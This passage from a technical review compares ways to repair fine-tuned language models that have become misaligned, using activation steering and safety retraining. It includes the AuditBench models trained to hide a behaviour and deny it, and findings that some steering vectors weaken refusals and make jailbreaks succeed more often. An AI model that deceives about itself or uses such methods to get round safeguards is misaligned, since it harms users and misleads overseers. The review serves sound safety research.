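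The result also suggests that the honesty direction survives harmful fine-tuning, as the safety signals studied by Cao and colleagues mostly did. The test by Herbster and colleagues shows only that the old direction still works in one damaged model, though they conclude that fine-tuning does not rotate the direction.

Further evidence comes from AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to hide a particular behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI investigator trying to discover the behaviour succeeded in 42–44% of cases without steering and in 83–91% when it could steer the suspect model towards honesty. With the benchmark's older honesty vector, it succeeded in only 35–39%. Steering helped to diagnose the hidden fault in this test, but a provider would still have to repair it.

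Herbster and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic study, from 2025, found that steering made models only slightly more honest and that fine-tuning worked better. Their own steering method reduced dishonesty on MASK by about 60%, compared with 15% in the Anthropic study. They attribute much of the difference to better contrasting examples and a more thorough search for the right layer. They did not fine-tune their own models for honesty, so fine-tuning might also have beaten the improved method.

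### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Anthropic's *persona vectors* can either suppress a trait after fine-tuning or prevent the model from learning it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to compute one for "evil". It is the same subtraction of averages that gives the refusal direction, but between the model's answers to the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one. After fine-tuning, an operator would subtract this vector, $\mathbf{e}$, to make the model less evil. The preventive version does the opposite. It *adds* the vector at every training step and removes it once training is finished:

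$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{e}.$$

This works because training changes the weights only as far as necessary to fit the data. Suppose the harmful examples are most probable when the activations are at 3 along the evil direction, and the original model is at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce a 3. If the added vector already supplies the 3, training does not need to change the weights in that direction, and the model returns to 0 when the vector is removed. If the vector supplied only 2, training would change the weights to produce the remaining 1. If it supplied 5, training would change them to produce −2, which is away from the trait.

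Real models can also learn a trait through directions or layers that the added vector doesn't cover. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on examples of either sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, the trait scores rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores after training with the strongest preventive vector.

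| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Preventive steering barely affected general ability. For each model and trait, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across the steering strengths tested, and the answers remained coherent. However, steering changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, which MMLU and coherence scores don't measure.

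Subtracting the vector while the model runs had a much stronger effect on the trait, bringing it below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89% except in Llama with the hallucination vector, where it fell to 40%. But Tang and colleagues applied this version to the original models, which already had little of either trait. Two of the developers of persona vectors recommend the preventive version because it preserves MMLU accuracy. The new results are consistent with that, but Tang and colleagues did not measure how steering after training affects MMLU accuracy.

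Kaczér and colleagues compared preventive steering with other defences during training. They trained models on insecure code or on harmful legal, medical or security advice, then asked general questions to see whether the misbehaviour had spread. Adding the evil vector during supervised fine-tuning was excellent at preventing this spread and kept the answers coherent. But in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores its own answers receive, it could stop the model from learning its task at all. The vector may have made the answers too poor to earn any reward.

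Mixing in carefully chosen harmless examples gave the best overall results. To choose them, the researchers compared how improbable each candidate answer was for the aligned model and for several deliberately misaligned ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average loss of misaligned models}-\text{loss of aligned model}}{\text{loss of aligned model}+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents extreme scores when the aligned model's loss is close to zero. An answer with a loss of 1 for the aligned model and 1.5 for the misaligned ones would score about 0.5. High-scoring examples work against the evil character most directly. Refusals made answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed them from the list.

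Kaczér and colleagues directly compared mixing other data into the fine-tuning set with preventive steering, which uses persona vectors, and found that mixing data worked in more situations. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that mixed training data can leave misalignment that appears only with particular prompt formats. They did not test preventive steering, which could have the same weakness.

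Stopping fine-tuning earlier may make repair unnecessary. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), early stopping avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while retaining over 90% of task performance. It worked for insecure code but not for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and the model could not learn the task without becoming misaligned.

### Retraining and steering on the same model

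Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tried both repairs on Gemma3-4B, a model that accepts images and text, after training it to give racist answers about photographs of faces. The trained model then misbehaved when asked about unrelated pictures. The score below runs from 0 to 100 and uses the worst of three answers to each question.

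| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 70.7 |
| Steered, best setting | 50.4 |
| Retrained on about 2,000 safe examples | 40.8 |

Retraining worked better, although Gulati and Raval tried steering at several layers and strengths and reported the best result. Their steering vector was the average difference between the activations of the damaged model and those of the original. Subtracting it at a strength of 1 therefore cancels the average shift in that layer. The score was still about 55 at a strength of 1.1, so much of the damage must vary between prompts or involve other layers. Raising the strength to 1.7 helped in one layer, but in another the score rose again to 69.1.

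Neither repair came close to OpenAI's results with GPT-4o. The safe examples came from a different subject area, but so did the health advice that almost completely repaired the insecure-code model. The much smaller model, the images and the harsher scoring could all have contributed to the difference.

OpenAI also applied both repairs to GPT-4o models trained on insecure code. Retraining on secure code reduced misaligned answers to at most 0.1%, and steering with the assistant direction reduced them to less than 1%. Side effects matter more than such a small difference in misalignment, but OpenAI gave no scores for general ability in its reports on these repairs. No published study compares boundary-based honesty steering with corrective retraining on the same damaged model.

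Both routes can work with little data. OpenAI used 120 to 200 corrective examples, and Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios with two answers each. If the result from the single damaged Llama holds more widely, a provider can use one honesty direction for several fine-tuned versions of a base model. The provider would need a new direction for each model family. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), directions transferred between families of small models changed behaviour but did not specifically correct the misalignment.

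Access to the model may determine which repair many customers can use. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to its weights. Steering requires access to the activations, so only the developer can steer a closed model. Preventive steering and RefusalGuard also require control of the training run.

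## What steering does to abilities and to safety when more is measured

Most of the side-effect figures so far come from researchers promoting a repair, and they mainly cover exam-style accuracy and ordinary harmless requests. In 2026, several teams tested steering as a general technique and measured much more. Their results show what else changes when an operator shifts a model's activations, and the claim that steering is non-invasive depends on those changes. The results don't show how well steering restores refusals, because the teams used aligned models that had not lost their safety through fine-tuning.

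### Twenty-three methods under the same conditions

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It uses SteerScope, a set of tests from October 2026, to compare 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen of the methods steer activations. The other four are baselines: two kinds of prompting, LoRA and SFT.

Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, whatever the question. Yang and colleagues took 500 concepts from a public catalogue of features in Gemma's activations and generated 72 pairs of answers for each. Each pair answers the same question, but only one answer expresses the concept. Another language model then scored the steered model's new answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared.

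Eleven more scores measure side effects. They cover the relevance and fluency of the answers, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, attack success and false refusals. SteerScope expresses each change as a share of the score's range $s_j$ and then takes the average:

$$d_j=\frac{x_j^{\text{before}}-x_j^{\text{after}}}{s_j},\qquad \text{average side effect}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}d_j.$$

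If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its scale of 0 to 2, for example, $d_j$ is 0.2. If MMLU accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, $d_j$ is 0.04. The sign is reversed for scores where lower is better. An average $d_j$ of 0.12 means the scores worsened by 12% of their range on average.

Raising the strength of a steering method generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. At every strength tested, the steering methods that made the model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did also had larger side effects. Prompting used a short instruction that another language model wrote for each concept. The best steering method, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

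Weighting all eleven scores equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. In at least 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both the intended effect and the side effects. When the weightings concentrated on a few scores, this share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

A-PSR still expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did. The task also suits prompting, because an instruction can name the concept. Restoring lost refusals by prompting seems harder, since a safety reminder had weak results in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

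### Steering against LoRA and full fine-tuning

SteerScope also compares steering with training on the same task, which is rare. The table shows results for 50 text-related concepts in English, with each method at its best overall strength. All three scores run from 0 to 2, and the best result is a high concept gain with two low losses.

| Method | 2B: concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | 9B: concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
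|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SFT | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Difference-in-means, the method used to compute the refusal direction and SafetyLock's shifts, had much less effect here than LoRA on both models. On the larger model, it also reduced relevance twice as much as LoRA did. On the smaller one, it reduced relevance slightly less than LoRA but fluency far more. SFT, which updates every weight, made the answers least relevant.

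A-PSR did much better than difference-in-means. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it made the model express the concepts far more strongly than LoRA did, with almost the same losses. It acts in every layer and adjusts its strength for each token, which probably helps limit the damage. But it learns its vectors by gradient descent, with 15 passes over the data for every concept, so it lacks the quick setup that makes steering attractive. It also needed more examples than difference-in-means to approach its full effect.

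Whether a method changes weights or activations is therefore a poor predictor of its side effects. Among steering methods, those that learn from the model's output generally had a better balance than those that only compute a direction from its activations. Most safety repairs advertised as low-cost only compute a direction.

The choice of layer limits how far these results apply. Every single-layer method steered layer 20, which is about halfway through the larger model but more than three-quarters of the way through the smaller one. Herbster and colleagues found that honesty steering worked best between a third and half of the way through, so difference-in-means might have done better on the smaller model at an earlier layer.

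LoRA may also have had poor settings. Its learning rate was more than five times as high on the larger model, where its concept gain was lower even though prompting and most steering methods did better. SFT covers only 20 concepts in the whole study and 13 to 15 in the table. In an earlier check, the automatic judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the correlation was only 0.58, so small differences in the table mean little.

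The task is the main limit on what these results can show about repair. To mention an arbitrary concept, a model has to depart from the question, so some loss of relevance is almost unavoidable. Restoring refusals only requires changing the model's answers to harmful requests, and a repair that changed only those answers could avoid most of these losses.

Yang and colleagues also tested the methods in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concepts usually appeared about as clearly as in English, but the answers often became less relevant and fluent. With difference-in-means on the smaller model, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61, and the method kept only 46% of the overall improvement. LoRA and A-PSR each kept 92%, and SFT kept 68%. The gap was smaller on the larger model, where difference-in-means kept 88%. A provider with customers in several languages could easily miss this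 damage by testing only in English.

### How steering one safety behaviour changes others

An average over eleven scores doesn't show which behaviours are most at risk. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each experiment reduced hallucination, reduced social bias or deliberately suppressed refusals, and then measured how all the other behaviours changed across 18 datasets.

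They call these unintended changes *entanglement* and summarise them as

$$\text{entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\right)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$. Squaring makes improvements count as much as losses and gives large changes extra weight. Changes of 1, 1 and 10 points give an entanglement of 5.8, although their average is 4.

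Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral or political judgement changed most, by more than 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. The social tests measure whether a model flatters the user, favours particular brands, describes itself as human-like or tries to prolong the conversation. In the worst case, one of these scores worsened by 76%.

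Steering also changed some behaviours that had no obvious connection with its target. Suppressing refusals worsened answers to everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma towards agreeing with left-leaning political statements by up to 28%, and Llama towards agreeing with right-leaning ones by up to 25%. Two methods both made Llama invent fewer facts, but one made it contradict text supplied by the user more often and the other less often.

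These results weaken the common argument that a repair is harmless if benchmark scores hold steady. SafetyLock's mathematics scores, for example, barely changed, but steering affects that kind of test least. A provider could see no loss on such a test even if the model had become more sycophantic.

Siu and colleagues did not measure the side effects of strengthening refusals, which is what a repair has to do. They left this out partly because their models already refused more than 95% of harmful requests, a reason that doesn't apply to a model whose refusals have weakened. Their other reason was that adding a refusal vector is known to make models refuse everything. This is too sweeping, since Abu Shairah and colleagues' ROSI edit strengthened refusals in several larger models with few extra false refusals. How such a repair affects sycophancy or moral judgement is still unknown, and its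 effects may not be the reverse of what happens when refusals are suppressed.

### What conditional steering gains

*Conditional steering* is one way to limit side effects. It adds the steering vector only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. Siu and colleagues compared this with two simpler approaches. In one, they rejected any steering setting that changed next-word predictions on Alpaca prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. In the other, they used the most effective setting without this check.

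Dropping the safeguard made steering more effective against refusals and hallucination, but often more than doubled the entanglement. When the target was refusal, conditional steering was as effective as steering without the safeguard, and its entanglement stayed close to the level seen with the safeguard. Conditional steering was also usually the most effective option against hallucination, and added only minor side effects.

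Conditional steering did worse with bias. Questions about bias resemble the Alpaca prompts that set the threshold, so the vector was often active when it should not have been. The condition also failed to prevent some serious side effects. After conditional steering against one type of hallucination, Llama complied with more harmful requests, agreed with more toxic statements and gave worse answers to moral questions.

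For a safety repair, how well the check that decides when to steer works matters as much as the steering vector. A poor check may explain why conditional steering caused so many false refusals in Chhabra and colleagues' comparison.

### Steering for harmless purposes can weaken refusals

Steering a model for a purpose unrelated to safety can also make it less safe. *The Rogue Scalpel*, a paper for ICLR 2026, reports that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Steering in directions that represented harmless concepts had a comparable effect.

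In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a realistic use of steering. They used harmless data to compute a vector to make models answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61–69% to 69–81% in three chat models, but it also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

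A wider audit found that steering can make models either more or less vulnerable to attacks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50.

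These extremes come from tests that combined steering with simple jailbreak prompts. On plain harmful requests, the change was typically below 15 points and averaged only 1.5 to 4.2 points over all traits and strengths. With jailbreaks, the average reached 20.6 points in one model. Steering alone seldom makes a model comply with everything, but it can remove much of the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

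The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised attack success, as one might expect. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it and made the models refuse more harmless requests. A better predictor was the angle between the steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$, measured by the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{r})=\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|\,\|\mathbf{r}\|}.$$

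Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With one type of jailbreak, its correlation with the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in the five larger models. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, there was no clear relationship.

Even a small overlap with the refusal direction can matter. According to Li and colleagues' fitted line for Qwen 32B, a steering vector with a cosine of −0.1 to that direction raises attack success by about 19 points more per unit of steering strength than a vector at right angles to it. For Llama-2-7B, the difference is only about 4 points. They conclude that larger models are more sensitive, but they used the same strength settings for every model. If steering vectors are longer in the larger models, the same setting changes the activations more, which could explain part of the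 trend.

Although this overlap predicts the damage, removing it prevents only a small part. When Li and colleagues subtracted the component along the refusal direction from every vector, the average change in attack success shrank by 15–25% in the five larger models. Refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers could also recreate the subtracted component.

### Removing the harmful component

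Two members of the same team published a more effective correction in August 2026. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, don't assume that the refusal direction is the right one to remove. They search for a direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ of length 1 whose removal makes the steering vector safe without spoiling its purpose:

$$\mathbf{v}^*=\mathbf{v}-(\hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}.$$

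For example, the vector $\mathbf{v}=(5,0)$ and the learned direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}=(0.6,0.8)$ have a dot product of 3, so the corrected vector is (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). It is at right angles to $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ and has length 4. The general version of the method then stretches this vector back to the original length of 5, giving (4, −3).

The search for $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is a constrained optimisation problem:

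$$\min_{\hat{\mathbf{u}}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{effect}}\leq\varepsilon,\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{false}}\leq 0.$$

The safety loss is high if the steered model assigns typical refusal words a lower probability than the original model does on harmful prompts. The first constraint keeps the model's answers close to those it gives with the uncorrected vector. The second is meant to prevent any rise in refusal words on harmless prompts. During the search, the software puts more weight on whichever constraint the current solution violates.

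Li and Kasneci named the method CAST, which is also the name of a well-known form of conditional steering. They tested it on three models with vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by people), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows average attack success across these traits and seven kinds of harmful prompt, with the worst single result in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
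|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction worked far better than removing the refusal direction. It also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that were not used in the search. Both Qwen models became safer than they were before steering. This is possible because the safety loss keeps falling when refusals become stronger than the original model's, so the corrected vector can push the model towards refusal.

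On average, the corrected vectors kept 105% of their intended effect for Qwen2.5-7B, 88% for Qwen2.5-14B and 113% for Llama. Li and Kasneci take the values above 100% as a sign that the harmful component had been working against the intended trait. If they rescaled the corrected vectors to their original length, that would be a simpler explanation, because rescaling strengthens whatever remains.

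False refusals stayed low with the corrected vectors, rising by at most 3.2 points on XSTest compared with the unsteered models and hardly changing on Alpaca. The second constraint was essential. In one test on Llama, leaving it out raised false refusals by 13.2 points, and leaving out both constraints raised them by 50.4. Any repair tuned only for low attack success could also raise false refusals.

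However, the correction complicates steering because it requires a separate optimisation for each vector on each model, using both harmful and harmless prompts. It leaves the model's weights unchanged but uses gradients, which many steering methods are meant to avoid. Li and Kasneci tested only aligned models, and their main experiments use the three traits that were easiest to steer. It is unknown whether the correction still works after a customer has fine-tuned the model.

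It would be most useful for steering with another purpose, such as honesty, where any effect on refusals is unintended. A safety repair changes refusals on purpose, so its main problem is avoiding adding false refusals.

### Steering against false refusals

Steering can also reduce false refusals. Xiong and colleagues computed a vector from harmless Alpaca instructions, pairing each one once with the start of a refusal and once with the start of a helpful answer. Steering towards the helpful answers cut refusals of other Alpaca requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma-7B, from 9% to 6% in Llama-2-7B and from 2% to 0% in Llama-3-8B. However, all three models became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

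That vector had no examples of harmful requests that the model should still refuse. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), tested whether such examples solve the problem. They tried five steering methods on four chat models. One of them, partial orthogonalisation, tries to separate false refusals from justified ones by computing two directions:

- $\mathbf{f}$, the average difference between activations on harmless prompts that sound dangerous and on ordinary harmless prompts
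- $\mathbf{t}$, the average difference between activations on truly harmful prompts and on ordinary harmless prompts

It then subtracts the component of $\mathbf{f}$ along $\mathbf{t}$ and deletes the remaining direction from the model's activations. In principle, this removes the reaction to alarming words but keeps the one to real harm.

The table shows results before and after steering. The first results column uses the hard part of OR-Bench. The figures for harmful requests come from a guard model's verdicts, and higher is safer.

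| Model | Suspicious-sounding prompts answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

With the method applied, the models answered many more harmless prompts and still handled plain harmful requests about as safely as before (first two columns). Their scores on MMLU and GSM8K changed by at most four points. But all four became easier to jailbreak. Difference-in-means, for which Goyal and Daumé included refusals of harmful requests among the examples to follow, reduced safety on jailbreaks even more, by 15 to 28 points.

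Their explanation is that a jailbreak disguises a harmful request so well that the request's activations are close to those of harmless prompts. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer prompts with such activations therefore also makes it more likely to answer the disguised request. The evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the activations, which may leave out directions that still separate the two kinds of prompt. The explanation is consistent with Mishra and colleagues' finding that activation monitors miss many reworded requests.

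Steering may not always weaken resistance to jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues reduced false refusals in one version of Gemma with almost no rise in jailbreak success, although a different set of jailbreaks might have given another result. A provider that steers an overcautious model to be more helpful still needs to test it with jailbreaks, because plain harmful requests would not have exposed the damage in Goyal and Daumé's models.

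### Side effects of safety training

Safety training also has side effects, and the most familiar is false refusals. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures with different shares of safety examples. They report that the model refused 63% of harmless XSTest prompts when the data contained no safety examples, 84% when 40% of the data was safety examples, and 97% when all of it was.

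It is plausible that false refusals can increase with the share of safety data, and the study is better evidence of this than of how common they are. The reported rates are doubtful because a model that has never trained on safety examples is unlikely to refuse 63% of harmless prompts. Other results in the paper imply a false refusal rate of 49% for the same small Llama after training on a standard mixture that includes safety examples.

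Liu and colleagues attribute false refusals to the repetitive wording of refusals in safety training data. In one safety dataset, only 4.8% of the two-word sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. A model can learn these phrases without learning exactly when to use them. A training penalty on the model's internal activations reduced false refusals by 35 points and left MMLU and GSM8K scores about the same. Much of the problem may therefore lie in how developers carry out safety training.

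The evidence on task scores is mixed. Training on a single refusal lowered scores almost not at all in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but much more in Aliev and colleagues' rerun. Sun and colleagues often saw large drops in accuracy after full fine-tuning on refusals alone.

Training can change social behaviour as well. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more sycophantic, more politically biased or less truthful. Steering disturbed some of the same behaviours in their own tests. Sycophancy and political views are worth checking after either kind of repair, although providers seldom test for them when checking that a model still does its job.

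Run-time steering is "non-invasive" in that it leaves the weights unchanged, but it can still have unintended effects on behaviour. A moderate vector can leave knowledge and reasoning almost intact while changing how the model treats harmful requests, flattery or moral questions. It is unclear whether safety training has more or fewer side effects, because none of these teams applied both kinds of repair to the same damaged model and then ran such a broad set of tests. SteerScope comes closest, and its ranking depended on the method. A-PSR had a better balance than LoRA on the larger model, while difference-in-means had a worse balance than LoRA on both models.

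When steering causes side effects, an operator can lower its strength, whereas making safety training milder usually requires training the model again.

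## What each repair costs a provider with many customised models

Repairing one model by safety training may take only minutes, but a provider with a thousand customised models has to multiply those minutes by a thousand. Activation-based repairs promise to avoid this by doing most of the work once and sharing the result. The total cost of a repair is, as before,

$$C = S + N\,s + Q\,r,$$

the sum of the shared preparation, the setup for every version and the running cost of every answer. Published comparisons mostly concern $s$, the setup per version. For the fastest repairs, including some that involve training, $s$ is now so small that other costs matter more.

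### A thousand versions of one model

Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 fine-tuned versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. The table scales the published repair times up to all 1,000. The times for DPO, SFT and SafetyLock come from Zhu and colleagues, the time for one-example training from Zhang and colleagues, and the time for HyperSafe from Aliev and colleagues. TRACE is the LoRA patch that its developers train once and add to every version.

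| Repair | Preparation | Setup per version | Total for 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 7,622 seconds | 2,117 hours |
| SFT, 2,000 examples | – | 779 seconds | 216 hours |
| One-example training | – | 0.02 GPU-hours | 20 GPU-hours |
| HyperSafe | 18 practice models and more, total unknown | under 1 minute | under 17 hours, plus preparation |
| TRACE | 21 minutes | 0.41 seconds | 28 minutes |
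| SafetyLock | 2–10 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 2–10 minutes |

The figures come from different models and hardware, and some are in GPU-hours while others are elapsed time, so a twofold or threefold difference between rows means little. But the gap between almost three months for DPO and a few minutes for SafetyLock is far too large for hardware differences to explain.

The dollar costs are small, though. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, with one GPU per run, repairing a thousand models would cost about $6,400 with DPO, $650 with SFT, $60 with one-example training and at most 50 cents with SafetyLock. SafetyLock would save only about $60 compared with one-example training, so even a slight difference in safety or side effects should matter more than the saving.

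Whether a repair involves training doesn't reliably predict how long it takes to set up. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, DirectionAlign, which resets some weights to their original values, took 1.33 GPU-hours per version, over 60 times as long as training on one example. By contrast, Seth and colleagues applied a weight patch to a smaller model in 4.3 seconds. At that rate, patching a thousand versions would take about 72 minutes.

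For some repairs, the computing time needed depends on whether the customised versions already exist. Vaccine hardens the base model before customisation, which took 1.09 GPU-hours in the same comparison. A provider that starts with the hardened model only has to do this once, but one that already has 1,000 versions must also customise each of them again. This may be why Aliev and colleagues list Vaccine's setup cost as a full training run per version.

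Some repairs also make the versions more expensive to store and serve. A provider can keep each version as a LoRA adapter and run them all from one copy of the base model. With rank 16 on two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, an adapter has about 8.4 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a thousand adapters take 17 GB. If safety training then updates every weight, each version becomes a separate 16 GB model, and a thousand of them take 16 TB. Training the repair as a LoRA or using a shared steering vector avoids this. HyperSafe's side network adds 240 to 320 million parameters per version, which would make it roughly 30 to 40 times as large as the adapter.

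### One version, or a new base model every few months

For a single version, one-example training is the fastest of these methods and DPO, at just over two hours, is the slowest. SafetyLock becomes faster overall than one-example training somewhere between the second and the ninth version. TRACE's shared patch becomes faster only from about 87 versions, based on its developers' timing of about 15 seconds per model for one-example training.

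Base models also go out of date, and the provider has to customise and repair every version again when it moves to a new one. If it moves all 1,000 versions every three months, SFT repairs take 866 hours a year, one-example training 80 hours and SafetyLock 9 to 41 minutes. If each customisation takes as long as an SFT repair, customisation takes another 866 hours a year, and one-example training adds only 9% to that.

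Each new base model also needs new steering settings, and the published setup times don't include the time to find them. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a list of 14 strengths to try for each vector. Testing each strength on the 330 HEx-PHI prompts would require generating 4,620 answers. Zhu and colleagues report an inference time of 0.97 seconds with SafetyLock. If that is the time per answer, the search would take about 75 minutes, at least seven times as long as extracting SafetyLock's directions.

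A provider can manage a 75-minute search for each base model. If every version needs its own strength, as in the SPECTRA experiments, the search takes 1,245 hours for a thousand versions, almost six times as long as repairing them all with SFT. Testing fewer strengths or using fewer prompts would shorten the search but risk choosing a worse setting.

Bao and colleagues avoid searching for a vector's strength by training the strength together with the vector. Their method needs up to 768 extra trial runs at the start, but they expect it to save runs overall after about 55 vectors. That estimate assumes that a training run takes as much compute as a test of one strength. Training one vector for Gemma-2-2B took between 1.5 and 8 minutes, longer than Zhang and colleagues needed to retrain a model three times as large on one example.

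### The computation that steering adds to each answer

Bao and colleagues also calculated how much computation steering adds when the model runs. For a residual stream of $n$ numbers, each layer performs about $24n^2$ operations per token, with $16n^2$ in the MLP and $8n^2$ in the attention module's weight matrices. Llama-2-7B, with $n = 4{,}096$ and 32 layers, performs about 12.9 billion operations per token. Adding a steering vector in one layer takes 4,096 more, an increase of about one part in three million. SafetyLock's online version needs 3,072 additions in Llama-3-8B, because it shifts 24 heads with 128 numbers each.

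A written safety prompt takes far more computation because the model has to process each of its tokens in every layer. Bao and colleagues give the example of a 100-token prompt placed before a 20-token request. They put the overhead at 84%, but their formula divides the extra work by the work for all 120 tokens. Reading the full input takes about six times as much work as reading the 20-token request alone.

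The safety prompt adds only 0.41% to the computation for each generated token, since the model also has to attend to the prompt. Counting the reading of the input as well, it adds about 68% to the computation for an exchange with a 128-token answer. With a request of 16,000 tokens, it accounts for only 0.77% of the work of reading the input. A server can store its intermediate results for a fixed opening prompt and reuse them for later requests, but each fine-tuned version would need its own stored copy.

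The same study proposes steering only four tokens of the prompt instead of every token. This cuts the computation for steering to a thirty-seventh, but the original amount was so small that the saving hardly matters. The better reason is to limit side effects. When Bao and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B to mention a given concept, its accuracy on a short version of GSM8K fell from 97% to about 7% with every token steered, but only to 78–79% with four.

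### Measured speed

The number of operations doesn't predict how long an answer takes, because a GPU spends much of its time moving data, and interrupting the model to change an activation can take far longer than the addition itself. So measured slowdowns vary: honesty steering added less than 1% to the time per token in Herbster and colleagues' test, while one package for truthfulness steering took 1.8 times as long as usual. Zhu and colleagues' measurements also suggest that safety prompts slow inference less than the operation counts imply. With Self-Reminder, which adds a reminder to the prompt, inference took 1.12 seconds, only 15% longer than with SafetyLock.

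The cost of activation-based fixes depends heavily on the serving software. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the standard version of vLLM cannot read or change activations. Their plug-in, which IBM released in its current form in November 2026, adds both functions. To save time, vLLM normally records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it for each token. Ordinary hooks, which interrupt the model between operations, work only with this replay switched off. The plug-in makes steering part of the recorded sequence, and Ko and colleagues describe the remaining slowdown as small. An operator can set the steering vector, layers and strength separately for each request, which suits a server with many customised models.

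*vLLM-Lens* (2026), an open-source plug-in in a UK government code repository, provides a more precise measurement. Generating 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model took about 20% longer with the plug-in than with plain vLLM. But in this test the plug-in copied out one layer's activations for every token, whereas steering only requires adding a vector. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that its vLLM-based software is 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as earlier research frameworks for steering, but this comparison does not show how much steering slows down plain vLLM.

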